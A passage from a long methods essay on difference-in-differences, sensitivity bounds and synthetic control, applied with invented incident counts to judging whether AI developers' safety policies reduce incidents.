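- If A's last big release came shortly before the policy, the fading burst looks like a benefit of the policy.
- If A's next release comes after the policy and its competitors release nothing, the policy looks worse than it is.
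- If the competitors release models after the policy and A does not, the policy looks better than it is, unless the policy is what held A's model back. In that case the missing burst is part of the effect.

Unequal press attention biases the comparison only if the inequality changes over time, since a constant difference cancels in a comparison of ratios. If reporters become more interested in A, perhaps because it is becoming the market leader, its recorded incidents rise relative to the others' and the policy looks worse than it is. If they lose interest after a scandal, the policy looks better than it is.

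These causes can occur together. A run of incidents attracts reporters, the bad press pushes the company to adopt a policy, and a few months later incidents and press coverage are both back to normal. Regression to the mean and fading attention then both make the policy look more effective than it was. If the scandal also leads reporters to look at the company's competitors, the comparison group's incident count rises, which exaggerates the policy's apparent effect further.

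### A test that would usually miss the drift

The standard precaution is to check whether the trends were parallel before the policy. In the invented example, this check would almost certainly miss the drift that could explain the whole result.

A had 10 incidents a month in the year before the rule and the comparison group had 20. If the counts are Poisson, the variance of each month's log ratio is about 1/10 + 1/20 = 0.15. To get the standard error of a slope fitted through 12 months, divide this by 143, the sum of the squared distances of the months from their midpoint, and take the square root:

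√(0.15/143) = 0.032

The true slope of −0.0186 is less than 0.6 standard errors from zero, so a test at the 5% level would detect it about 9% of the time. The same test would give a false positive 5% of the time if there were no drift.

Finding no difference in trends before the policy would therefore be very weak evidence that the trends were parallel. Even if the estimated slope were zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.063 to 0.063 a month. Over a year on each side of the policy, a difference in trends within that range could make a policy with no effect appear to do anything from cutting the incident rate by 53% to doubling it.

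To detect the drift 80% of the time, the analyst would need about 24 times as many incidents a month, or 35 months of pre-policy data instead of 12. The longer record seems easier to get, but it helps only if the drift was steady throughout. It may not have been, because three years before a release gate a developer was probably selling different models to different people.

### Roth's survey of published papers

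In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth (2022) investigated how well tests for pre-trends work in practice. He searched three leading economics journals for papers published between 2014 and June 2018 and found 70 with an event-study plot. Most did not have usable data, and others lacked standard errors, a baseline period or a causal claim, which left 12. None of the 12 discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out.

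For each paper, Roth calculated how steep a linear pre-trend would have to be for the usual test to detect it 50% or 80% of the time. A study fails this test if any single coefficient from before the policy is statistically significant. He then calculated how a trend that steep would affect the paper's estimate. The medians below are calculated from his figures for the individual papers, with the range in brackets.

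| Across the 12 papers | Trend detected 50% of the time | Trend detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals that miss the true average effect | 45% (9% to 76%) | 80% (14% to 98%) |
| Extra bias in the average effect after passing the test | 12% (−25% to 48%) | 15% (−29% to 64%) |
| Extra bias in the first period's effect after passing the test | 51% (−29% to 103%) | 58% (−34% to 120%) |

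The first row should be 5%. In the worst case, a trend that the test would miss half the time produced a bias larger than the paper's reported effect.

Roth explains the low power using a case with one period before the baseline and one after it. A linear trend moves both estimates away from zero by the same amount, in opposite directions. If the two estimates are equally noisy, the chance of detecting the trend equals the chance of finding a false effect. A trend that the test detects half the time therefore produces a false effect half the time, ten times as often as a 5% test should. The problem is worse with several periods after the policy, because the bias keeps growing.

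The other two rows show a separate problem, which arises because researchers tend to keep the studies that pass. Suppose A's incidents are drifting down relative to its competitors'. The earlier months should then lie above the baseline month on the plot, but they are most likely to look flat if A happened to have an unusually high count in the baseline month. That high count also makes every month after the policy look better, which exaggerates the policy's effect. Roth proves that if the groups were diverging in one direction and all the estimates are equally noisy and equally correlated, the bias is always worse among studies that pass the test. If the trends really were parallel, keeping only the studies that pass the usual two-sided test adds no bias.

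There are two reasons not to apply his numbers directly to other studies. The papers in these journals may be a selected group, since an obvious pre-trend can keep a paper from being published. He also assumed that the difference in trends was linear. A difference that accelerates is harder to detect and biases the estimate more, and the reverse is true of one that levels off.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proposes a test that uses only untreated observations, which avoids the extra distortion if the noise is independent and equally large everywhere. Under the same condition, comparing yearly averages in the invented example also avoids it, because the slope within the first year is unrelated to that year's average. But the original bias of 12d remains. In simulations by Abadie and colleagues, even when the data passed the test, the alternative estimator was still more biased than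 an ordinary event study in most cases, because it compares later outcomes with all the earlier periods instead of only the most recent one.

### Is it still worth testing?

Abadie and colleagues think so. They imagine a pool of possible studies, of which a share θ have diverging trends. The test catches a share π of these and wrongly rejects a share α of the sound ones. Write s for the bias of a flawed study that passes, relative to the bias of flawed studies in general. The average bias among studies that pass, divided by the average bias without any test, is

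s·(1 − π) / [(1 − π)·θ + (1 − α)·(1 − θ)]

Testing helps if this is below 1. If half the studies are flawed, the test catches half of those, and false alarms are rare, then testing helps unless the bias is about 50% worse or more in the flawed studies that pass. For the average effect, the increase in bias is well below 50% in 11 of the 12 papers Roth examined and about 50% in the twelfth. For the first period's effect, it is above 50% in seven of them.

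A simulation in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) gives a similar result. With a steady drift of a tenth of a standard deviation per period and no true effect, 72% of all runs showed a significant effect, compared with 25% of the runs that passed the pre-trend test. Testing removed most of the false findings, but the remaining rate was still five times the expected 5%.

When incidents are few, however, testing for pre-trends barely reduces bias. If the test catches only 9% of flawed studies and rejects 5% of sound ones, and half the studies are flawed, the formula gives 0.98, meaning that screening would reduce the average bias by 2% even if passing adds no extra distortion. Plotting the earlier months does little harm and would reveal a very large divergence, but passing the test should add almost no confidence in a study of one AI developer.

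Abadie and colleagues had much better data, based on divorce laws in 48 US states over 41 years. Even so, their standard test, which should have rejected 5% of the sound studies, rejected 15%. A version with the correct false-alarm rate detected only 31% of the flawed studies.

### Parallel before, but not after

Even a perfect test of trends before the policy could not confirm the assumption behind difference-in-differences, which is that the trends would have been parallel across the policy date without the policy. According to the documentation of the did package, a widely used program for these estimates, the assumption can hold in earlier periods and fail in the current one, or the reverse. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) likewise concludes that an estimate of the effect can be invalid when earlier trends pass a test and valid when they fail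 it.

This can happen when something else changes at the same time. Roth gives the example of a state that raises its minimum wage and reforms unemployment insurance together. OpenAI's overlapping safety measures of August and September 2026 pose the same problem. Even if its incidents had closely tracked Anthropic's until then, a later divergence would not show which measure caused it. Roth's other example is a recession that begins after the policy and hits one group harder. Similarly, a new kind of jailbreak that works mainly on one company's models would affect that company's incidents more than others'.

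Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, suggests a useful further check, which is to compare two guesses about what would have happened to the treated group without the policy. The usual guess is that it would have changed as the comparison group did after the policy. The alternative is that it would have kept changing as it did before the policy. Suppose that incidents at A and its competitors were flat for two years before A's rule, so the pre-trends were perfectly parallel. After the rule, A's incidents rose from 10 a month to 12, while its competitors' grew by half. If A would otherwise have stayed at 10, the rule increased incidents by 20%. If A would otherwise have grown at its competitors' rate, to 15, the rule reduced them by 20%.

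No test of earlier trends can show which of these two guesses is right. The sign of the effect depends on whether the cause of the competitors' second-year increase would also have raised A's incidents. If both guesses had been 15, the conclusion would be much safer. Leavitt therefore treats parallel pre-trends as necessary but not sufficient for a robust result.

How much a failed pre-trends test proves depends on which version of parallel trends the analyst assumed. *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020) distinguishes a version that covers every group and period from a weaker one that covers only the periods after adoption begins. A pre-trend contradicts the first version but is only indirect evidence against the second, although it would be odd to expect two developers whose incident rates were diverging until March to move together from April.

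A pre-trend also does not mean that the policy had no effect. Roth and colleagues list this among the problems with pre-trend tests, since researchers may still want to learn about the policy after finding a pre-trend. If A's incidents had been falling by 1% a month relative to its competitors', and would have kept falling at that rate, the drift alone would have produced an apparent reduction of 11%, a little over half of the estimated 20%. The rule would still have cut incidents by about 10%. If A's incidents had instead been rising by 1% a month relative to its competitors', the rule's true effect would be a reduction of 29%, and the simple estimate would be too small.

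### Putting the burden of proof on similarity

An ordinary pre-trend test assumes that the trends were parallel until the data show otherwise, so a study with hardly any data nearly always passes. Dette and Schumann (2023), in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, propose to reverse this. The analyst first sets a threshold U below which a difference would be negligible, and then tests

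H₀: |difference| ≥ U against H₁: |difference| < U

In an equivalence test, rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the trends were similar, and a study with little data fails to reject it. The test can apply to the largest difference in any period before the policy, the average difference, or the root mean square, which unlike the average doesn't let positive and negative differences cancel.

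Medical regulators often prescribe the threshold U, but there is no agreed threshold for AI incidents. When no value is obvious, Dette and Schumann suggest reporting the smallest threshold at which the data would pass the test. If that threshold is small compared with the estimated effect, a pre-trend probably did not create the effect.

If the analyst applies the same logic to the slope in the invented example, the smallest drift they could rule out at the 5% level is 1.645 × 0.032 = 0.053 a month, even if the estimated slope were exactly zero. Over a year on each side, that drift could produce a false reduction of 47%. Ruling out a drift large enough to explain the 20% reduction would require at least eight times as many incidents. Dette and Schumann's tests also rely on a large number of units, and here there are only a handful of developers. The equivalence test is still preferable because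 an analyst with too little data would fail it but pass the ordinary test.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, go a step further and change the confidence interval as well. They measure how severely trends departed from parallel, from one period to the next, before the policy. If this severity is above a chosen limit M, the analyst reports no effect at all. If it is below M, they assume that the departures afterwards were no more severe than those before, and widen the interval to allow for them:

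estimate ± (κ × estimated severity + allowance for noise)

The number κ grows with the length of the period after the policy, since departures can accumulate. In large samples, the resulting interval contains the true effect at least 95% of the time among studies that pass. Roth found that the usual procedure lacks this property. The guarantee holds only if the true severity is well away from M, because otherwise whether the study passes depends on chance.

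Researchers reanalysing a Vietnamese reform that abolished some district councils tested whether trends had already differed before the reform. Two outcomes passed, but a third, the presence of agricultural centres, failed so badly that they reported no estimate for it. This seems a good practice for evaluating AI safety policies, where people will want a number even when the test fails.

The method gives intervals too wide to be useful on sparse monthly data. Chance alone gives the month-to-month change in A's log ratio a standard deviation of about 0.55, so the average severity would be about 0.44 even if the trends were parallel. With severity averaged this way, κ is 12 for a year of monthly outcomes, and the interval would extend to an increase of more than a hundredfold. Yearly totals give a narrower interval. With two earlier years at the same incident rates and no true departure from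 parallel trends, the interval around A's ratio of 0.8 would typically run from about 0.4 to 1.5, compared with 0.60 to 1.07 if the analyst assumes parallel trends.

It can also be unclear what counts as the sample. Mikhaeil and Harshaw illustrate their method with a Virginia law on carrying guns, using Maryland for comparison, but they had only statewide crime rates, so they had to invent county-level data to demonstrate the calculation. A researcher with one incident series per developer has the same problem.

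de Chaisemartin (2026), in *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, offers a method designed for just two series. It calculates the change in the gap between the two groups in every earlier period and checks whether the change at the policy date is unusually large among them. This doesn't require parallel trends. The gap may drift steadily, provided that the typical size of its changes stays the same.

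To keep false alarms at 5%, the method needs about 20 changes, counting the one at the policy date. Twenty months of earlier data would provide enough month-to-month changes, but these are so noisy that the method would rarely detect a 20% reduction. Year-to-year changes would be less noisy but would require 20 years of earlier data. The method also assumes a continuous outcome, but monthly incident counts of 0, 1 and 2 produce many ties.

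### Subtracting a linear trend

The most direct way to handle a drift is to estimate and remove it. The analyst adds a term d·t for the treated developer to the regression, so the estimated policy effect is A's departure from its own trend relative to the others. If the drift is a straight line and would have continued without the policy, this removes the bias completely.

Allowing for a difference in trends makes the estimated effect less precise. In the invented example, fitting one trend to both years together doubles the standard error of the effect, from 0.149 to 0.30. Fitting it only to the earlier year and extending it forward raises the standard error to 0.42. If the estimated drift happened to be −0.0186, the second method would put A's effect at zero, with a 95% interval from a 56% reduction to a 126% increase. That interval fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to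 help anyone decide whether to keep the rule.

A trend fitted to both years can also absorb a real effect that builds up gradually. Suppose the gate's effect grows steadily over its first year and averages a 20% reduction. A regression that allows for one straight line and one sudden jump attributes nearly all of this reduction to the line and estimates the jump at less than 2%. The policy would seem to have failed because it took time to work. Fitting the trend only to the months before the policy avoids this.

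Neither version corrects for a spike in incidents just before the policy. The spike tilts the fitted trend upward, which makes the estimated benefit too large, as it does in an interrupted time series.

The choice should therefore depend on why the trends differed. If A had been losing users to its competitors steadily for years, a linear adjustment is reasonable, though dividing incidents by use would be better. If a scandal prompted the policy, a linear adjustment is likely to make the estimate worse, and leaving out the months around the scandal makes more sense. If nobody knows the reason, extending the earlier trend is a guess, and so is assuming that the trend would have flattened on the day the policy began.

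Analysts should also make this choice before they see the results. If they add a trend only when a test finds one, the test's low power becomes a problem again. In the invented example, they would leave the drift uncorrected about nine times in ten. Roth advises relying less on significance tests and more on knowledge of the setting. For an AI developer, that means finding out when the company decided on the policy, what had just gone wrong, how fast usage was growing and which models came out in the months before and after. If analysts can then say how large the remaining drift might plausibly be, they can report a range of effects instead of picking a single trend.

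## Bounds on the effect when trends are not parallel

No test can establish that A's incidents would have followed the same trend as its competitors' without the release gate. But an analyst can ask how far the trends would have to diverge after the policy to overturn the result. If only a very large divergence would overturn it, the result can still be credible despite considerable doubt about parallel trends.

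Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed a widely used method for bounding the effect, building on earlier work by Manski and Pepper on US gun laws. The analyst treats the estimate as the sum of the policy's effect and the difference in trends that would have existed without the policy, assumes a limit on that difference, and reports every effect consistent with the estimate and the limit.

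### From one estimate to a range

An event study gives an estimate β_t for each period t, measured from the last period before the policy (t = 0). Each estimate is a sum:

β_t = τ_t + δ_t

Here τ_t is the effect of the policy, and δ_t is the trend violation, the amount by which the gap between the two groups would have changed since period 0 without the policy. Assuming no anticipation, τ_t is zero before the policy, so the earlier estimates show δ_t directly. The estimates after the policy show only the sum of τ_t and δ_t.

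Parallel trends sets δ_t to zero after the policy. Rambachan and Roth let it take any value within limits that depend on the earlier violations. The possible effects are then

β_t − (largest possible δ_t) ≤ τ_t ≤ β_t − (smallest possible δ_t)

Econometricians call this range the identified set. It would remain even with unlimited data, and sampling error makes the reported interval wider still.

### Limiting the violation by its earlier size

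The relative-magnitudes restriction assumes that the gap changes by no more from one period to the next after the policy than M̄ times its largest change before it:

|δ_(t+1) − δ_t| ≤ M̄ × max over s < 0 of |δ_(s+1) − δ_s|, for every t ≥ 0

Setting M̄ to 0 is equivalent to assuming parallel trends. At M̄ = 1, violations after the policy can be as large as the largest one before it, in either direction.

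In this version of the example, the rule does nothing and the steady drift accounts for A's whole 20% reduction. We group the months into half-years. The comparison group has 20 incidents a month in the first year and 30 in the second.

| Half-year (invented) | A's incidents per month | Log ratio of A to the comparison group | Change from the last half-year before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before the rule | 10.6 | −0.637 | +0.112 |
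| 2, before the rule | 9.5 | −0.749 | 0 |
| 3, after the rule | 12.7 | −0.861 | −0.112 |
| 4, after the rule | 11.3 | −0.973 | −0.224 |

The estimates for the two half-years after the rule are −0.112 and −0.224, or reductions of 11% and 20%. The only earlier violation is also 0.112 in size. By the end of the first half-year under the rule, the gap could therefore have moved by up to 0.112 × M̄ without any policy effect, and by the end of the second by up to 0.224 × M̄. Ignoring sampling error, these are the possible effects:

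| M̄ | First half-year after the rule | Second half-year after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11% | −20% |
| 0.5 | −15% to −5% | −29% to −11% |
| 1 | −20% to 0 | −36% to 0 |
| 2 | −29% to +12% | −49% to +25% |

The bounds just reach zero at M̄ = 1. This is the breakdown value, the smallest trend violation, relative to those before the policy, at which we can no longer conclude that the rule worked. An analyst who allowed a violation only half as large as the earlier one would have wrongly concluded that it did.

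The breakdown value would be 2 if the estimates were twice as large, at −0.224 and −0.448. A would then have had about 122 incidents in the year after the rule instead of 144. The breakdown value would also be 2 if the earlier violation were half as large, which would take only three or four fewer incidents at A in the first half-year, before the rule existed.

### Limiting how sharply the trend can bend

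The smoothness restriction starts from a straight line. It assumes that the slope of the violation changes by no more than M from one period to the next:

|(δ_(t+1) − δ_t) − (δ_t − δ_(t−1))| ≤ M

At M = 0 the earlier drift continues exactly, as it does when an analyst subtracts a linear trend. In the example, the gap would have fallen by another 0.112 in each half-year without the rule, so the estimated effect is zero in both. With a larger M, the possible effects range from −M to +M in the first half-year and from −3M to +3M in the second, because a change in slope in the first half-year carries over into the second. No value of M supports the claim that the rule reduced incidents, whereas the relative-magnitudes restriction supports it for any M̄ below 1.

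The choice between the restrictions can reverse a finding. Rambachan and Roth re-examined a study of how US laws requiring school districts to bargain with teachers' unions affected pupils' later employment. The original estimate for women was negative and statistically significant. But women's employment had already been falling, and when Rambachan and Roth assumed that this trend would have continued in a nearly straight line, the whole interval was positive.

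*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes extrapolating a trend to get a single estimate when the trend fits the pre-policy data well, and reporting bounds when it does not. With only two half-years of pre-policy data, checking the fit is useless because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

### Which restriction suits an AI developer

Smoothness is believable when the cause of the drift changes slowly. If A's use grows by 3% a month and its competitors' by 5%, A's relative incident count drifts by about as much as in the example. The analyst can then use knowledge of usage to choose M. If the competitors' growth might slow from 5% to 4% a month, the slope would change by about 0.06 per half-year. Setting M to 0.06 gives an effect between −6% and +6% in the first half-year, and between −16% and +20% in the second.

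Model releases, scandals and new jailbreaks cause jumps, so the relative-magnitudes restriction suits these events better. But the earlier period has to contain similar events. If A released no major model in the year before its rule and two in the year after, the largest earlier violation of parallel trends is a poor guide to the later ones.

The difference matters most when a developer adopts a policy after a spike. Suppose A goes from 10 incidents a month to 16, adopts a rule that does nothing, and returns to 10, while the comparison group stays at 10 throughout. The difference-in-differences estimate is −6 incidents a month. Extending the rise in a straight line predicts 22 incidents, so smoothness with M = 0 gives an effect of −12. The relative-magnitudes bounds at M̄ = 1 run from −12 to 0, which includes the true effect of 0.

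Choosing M̄ = 1 here has some theoretical support. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) models a training programme that selects people after a period of low earnings. In the model, a fixed share of any temporary shock persists into the next period, so the violation shrinks by that factor each period and is never larger than the one before. If selection instead depends on the last period before the policy, the first rebound is exactly as large as the earlier shock, and M̄ = 1 only just covers it.

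Knowing the direction of the drift can narrow the range. If A was clearly losing users to its competitors and would have kept losing them, its relative count would not have risen without the rule. Ruling out upward violations at M̄ = 1 moves the lower end of the first half-year's range from −20% to −11% and leaves the upper end at 0.

### Breakdown values in real studies

Rambachan and Roth applied the relative-magnitudes restriction to France's July 2009 cut in value-added tax on sit-down restaurants, from 19.6% to 5.5%. Before the cut, restaurants' profits had not moved in parallel with those of other service firms, and a pre-trend test rejected parallel trends (p < 0.01). Even so, the 95% interval for the effect on 2009 profits at M̄ = 1 ran from roughly +7% to +36%, and the breakdown value was about 2.

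HonestDiD, Rambachan and Roth's free software, includes an example on the expansion of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The breakdown value for the first-year effect on insurance coverage is again about 2. Under the smoothness restriction, the result no longer holds once the slope is allowed to change by somewhere between two and three percentage points a year.

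Other results are much more fragile. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, reports breakdown values of 0.30 for comments a day and 0.50 for the number of people commenting. In *High Volume Low Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (2026), which has 40 treated hospitals, the breakdown value is about 0.06, so a trend violation only 6% as large as the largest earlier one would make the result statistically insignificant.

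A finding with a low breakdown value may still be true, and no particular value guarantees that a finding is correct. Rambachan and Roth suggest 1 as a natural benchmark when the periods before and after the policy are about equally long. The restriction allows a violation just inside the bound and excludes one just outside it. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, replace the bound with a probability distribution for the violations after the policy, given those before it.

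### Noise, time and new shocks

The breakdown value of 1 in A's example does not account for sampling error, which is a serious omission with so few incidents. If the counts are Poisson, the earlier change of 0.112 has a standard error of about 0.22, so chance would typically produce an apparent violation of about 0.18 even if the trends were parallel. The estimate for the first half-year after the rule has a 95% interval from a 41% reduction to a 35% increase, so it is not statistically significant even before the analyst allows for any violation.

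Monthly data make this worse. By chance alone, the largest of the 11 month-to-month changes in the year before the rule would typically be about 1 on the log scale, which is close to a threefold change in the ratio. HonestDiD's intervals allow for error in the earlier estimates, but they cannot make up for imprecise data.

According to a post on a World Bank research blog, a longer record before the policy gives a difference in trends more time to emerge, and can narrow the intervals when the analyst limits how sharply trends can change. Under relative magnitudes, however, the largest earlier violation can grow but not shrink as the analyst adds periods.

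The bounds also widen with time since the policy, because small violations accumulate. If a gate cut A's incidents by a steady 20% and the largest earlier violation was 0.112, the breakdown value would be 2 for the first half-year, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the fourth. In the French study, the interval for the average effect over four years was about twice as wide as the one for 2009, and it included zero at M̄ = 1. This makes the effects of release gates harder to establish, because their benefits probably build up slowly.

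A sudden new confounder may cause more bias than the bounds allow for. The French tax cut coincided with a recession, and Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that the recession may have affected restaurants more than any earlier shock had. Similarly, an analyst with data from a quiet 2025 could not have calculated how much the model break-ins of July 2026, and the searches of company records that followed, would change incident counts. The analyst can choose a larger M̄ to allow for such events, but would have to choose it by judgement because the data don't provide a measurement.

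### When the earlier drift was anticipation

So far the calculation has treated A's earlier decline as a trend violation. It could also be an early effect of the policy, and Fenaroli shows how to allow for both. Write φ₀ for the effect of anticipation in the last period before the policy. Then

τ₁ = β₁ + φ₀ − δ₁

If stricter testing had already lowered A's incidents by about 5% in the second half-year (φ₀ = −0.05), only 0.062 of the earlier decline would be a trend violation. The effect in the next half-year would be −0.162 before allowing for later violations, and the breakdown value would rise from 1 to 2.6. If A had instead rushed out a model that raised incidents by about 5%, the breakdown value would fall to 0.4.

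Because the incident record is the same in both cases, an outsider who does not know when A's staff learned of the rule cannot tell a fairly robust result from a very fragile one. When there is a clear gap between a policy's announcement and its start, as with many laws, Fenaroli uses that period to work out how much anticipation is plausible.

### Comparing different guesses about the counterfactual

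If the earlier trends happen to be exactly parallel, the relative-magnitudes bounds shrink to a single point, however large M̄ is. They therefore miss Leavitt's concern that the comparison group may have changed course after the policy. His discordance-based analysis replaces the largest earlier violation with a different yardstick:

|δ₁| ≤ M × (largest discordance)

To find the discordances, the analyst measures how far each group's changes before the policy lie from the comparison group's change after the policy. Each earlier change is an alternative guess about what would have happened to the treated group without the policy.

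In the half-yearly example, the comparison group's incidents rose from 20 to 30 a month when A's rule began, a log change of 0.405. Before the rule, the comparison group's change was 0 and A's was −0.112. The largest discordance is therefore 0.405 + 0.112 = 0.517, and the breakdown value for the first half-year falls from 1 to 0.112/0.517 = 0.22. At M = 1, the effect could range from a 47% reduction to a 50% increase.

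A violation of 0.112 would overturn the result under either method, but the methods divide it by different benchmarks. Their breakdown values are therefore not comparable, and a study should report the size of the violation as well as the ratio.

Leavitt's example is South African mining districts, which lost much of their foreign workforce in the mid-1970s. This raised the far-right vote there by an estimated 11 percentage points, using difference-in-differences. Earlier trends had differed by at most 3 points, so the breakdown value under the usual method is 3.20, or 1.93 after allowing for sampling error. But the far-right vote also jumped in districts without mines, by far more than in any earlier period. Under the discordance-based method, these values fall to 0.71 and 0.41.

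The jump may have had a common cause, such as the Soweto uprising of 1976, so parallel trends could still hold. Leavitt therefore treats a low value as a sign that the conclusion depends on the assumption, not as evidence that the assumption is false.

### Asking how strong a hidden cause would have to be

*Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that does not require data from several earlier periods. It assumes that trends would be parallel among units that share certain characteristics, some of which the analyst has not measured. The analyst then asks how strong the unmeasured characteristics would have to be to explain away the result.

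The method writes the ATT as a weighted average of the units' changes in outcome. Treated units get positive weights, and untreated units get negative weights that are larger if they resemble the treated ones. This set of weights is the Riesz representer. Leaving out a confounder distorts both the weights and the predicted changes, and the bias depends on the two errors together:

|bias| ≤ S × C_Y × C_D

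The analyst estimates the scale S from the data. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in outcome changes that the confounder would explain. C_D² is the proportion by which including the confounder would raise the average odds of being treated. It measures how much better the analyst could predict who adopts the policy.

Suppose half of a large group of companies adopt a safety rule, and their incidents fall by 20% relative to the others'. If the log changes within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the analyst has no other information about the companies, S is 0.6. A confounder could then account for the whole fall if it explained about 31% of the remaining variation in incident changes and had an equally strong influence on adoption. Bach and colleagues call this percentage the robustness value.

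To judge whether 31% is a lot, the analyst can leave out a known characteristic, such as company size, and see how much it explains. If no measured characteristic explains nearly that much, a hidden cause that strong seems less likely, though hidden causes may not resemble measured ones. When data from earlier periods are available, the analyst can also calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the differences in trends in those periods.

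The Riesz method requires many independent units. In simulations by Bach and colleagues with 500 units, the estimated robustness value averaged 0.134 when the true value was 0.10, and was often zero. A law that applied to hundreds of companies using AI might provide a large enough sample, but one developer's release gate would not.

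## Synthetic control

Bounds show how much a conclusion depends on the comparison group. Synthetic control is meant to improve that group by giving some untreated units more weight than others. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) explains that when the units are few and large, such as countries, a mixture of several untreated units often resembles the treated unit even if no single one does.

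### Choosing the weights

The untreated units that may enter the mixture form the donor pool. Call the treated unit number 1, and give each donor j a weight w_j. The estimated counterfactual in month t is

Ŷ_1t(0) = Σ_j w_j·Y_jt

and the weights come from a minimisation:

minimise Σ_h v_h·(X_h1 − Σ_j w_j·X_hj)²

subject to w_j ≥ 0 for every donor and Σ_j w_j = 1

Each X_h is something measured before the policy, such as the incident rate in one earlier month or the number of users, and v_h is the importance given to matching it. One way to choose the v_h is to compute weights from the first half of the pre-policy period and keep the v_h whose weights best predict incident rates in the second half. The estimated effect in any month after the policy is Y_1t − Ŷ_1t(0).

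| Incidents per million conversations (invented) | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4, after the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated developer | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Donor 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Donor 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Donor 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

An equal mix of donors 1 and 2 reproduces the treated developer's rate exactly in the three earlier quarters, so donor 3 gets no weight. The same mix gives 9 in the fourth quarter, so the estimated effect is 7 − 9 = −2. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of the three donors would give an increase of 0.33, because it would weight donor 3 equally even though its rate moved quite differently.

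Zero weights are typical. In Abadie's main example, the effect of the 1990 reunification on West Germany's income per head, only five of 16 donor countries received any weight: Austria (0.42), the United States (0.22), Japan (0.16), Switzerland (0.11) and the Netherlands (0.09). Their weighted average income per head in the 1980s was $15,802, close to West Germany's $15,809, while the unweighted average for all 16 was $13,669. A reader who knows these countries can judge whether the combination makes sense, which is harder with a regression.

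The synthetic control weights also depend only on data from before the policy, so a developer planning a release gate could publish them before the gate began. This would show that it hadn't picked the competitors after seeing which ones made the gate look best.

### Why the earlier fit has to be long and close

Difference-in-differences assumes that outside events move every developer's incident rate by the same amount. Synthetic control allows for a more general model. In a simple form, the rate without the policy is

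Y_jt(0) = δ_t + λ_t·μ_j + ε_jt

where δ_t is a change common to everyone, λ_t is the strength of some outside influence in month t, μ_j is developer j's sensitivity to it, and ε_jt is noise. If a new kind of jailbreak starts circulating, λ_t rises, and developers whose models are easier to jailbreak see a larger increase in incidents.

A good mixture has the same sensitivity as the treated developer. Nobody observes the sensitivities μ_j, but a mixture with the wrong one will diverge from the treated developer whenever λ_t moves, unless noise cancels the difference. Noise can easily do this over three months but is unlikely to over sixty. Abadie explains that when the pre-policy fit is close, the possible bias shrinks with more pre-policy periods and grows with more noise or more donors. More donors offer more ways to match the treated developer's path by accident.

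This is a serious problem for incident counts. In the self-driving series that Abraham and colleagues studied, chance could account for most of the month-to-month variation. A mixture that closely matched such a series before the policy would mostly be matching noise, so it would fit poorly afterward whether or not the policy worked. Using yearly totals would reduce the noise, but few AI products have been in use for enough years.

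Ferman and Pinto (2019) show in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* that if the fit is imperfect and adoption is related to unobserved causes of the outcome, the estimate is generally biased no matter how many pre-treatment periods there are. Adoption would be related to such a cause if developers adopted a safety policy because their models were unusually easy to misuse.

A pre-policy period with few incidents is as poor a guide for synthetic control as it is for bounds. If no serious jailbreak circulated before the policy, developers with very different weaknesses could have perfectly matching incident rates in that period.

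### When no mixture can match

A weighted average can't be higher than its highest member. In the running example, developer A had 10 incidents a month before its release gate, and one version of the comparison group consisted of four developers with 5 each. Any weighted average of the four is 5 a month, so no choice of weights comes close to A's 10.

Grok's image tool is a much more extreme case. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026, shortly before X restricted the tool that month. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) put her count at about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. The other top five websites for such content averaged 79 an hour, according to the full version of the story, The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of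 undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

If 79 is the average for each site, the five sites together produced 395 an hour. Even if one site had produced all 395 and received all the weight, the synthetic Grok would have reached only 6% of Grok's figure. If 79 is the combined figure, the limit is about 1%. Either way, a synthetic Grok built from these sites would miss nearly all of the outcome, so its gap from the real Grok would be almost useless for measuring the restriction's effect.

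Rescaling the outcome sometimes helps. An analyst can divide incidents by use, work with growth rates, or subtract each developer's earlier average. Ferman and Pinto find that this last method can substantially improve on difference-in-differences. Rescaling would not fix the Grok comparison, which would still need a donor that also had a fourteenfold surge over the New Year.

Rescaling each developer's count by its own first-year average creates a different problem, because all four donors, and every mixture of them, then match A's first-year average perfectly. The donors' incidents later grew by between 20% and 80%, so A's counterfactual could be anything from 12 to 18 incidents a month, and the effect of the gate anything from zero to a 33% reduction. The estimate within that range would depend on which mixture best fits A's individual months, and if those months differ only by chance,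 the estimate would be arbitrary.

### Two extensions

Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, correct for a poor fit instead of giving up. They train a model on the donors to predict later outcomes from earlier ones, and write m_j for its prediction for unit j. The corrected counterfactual is

Σ_j w_j·Y_jt + (m_1 − Σ_j w_j·m_j)

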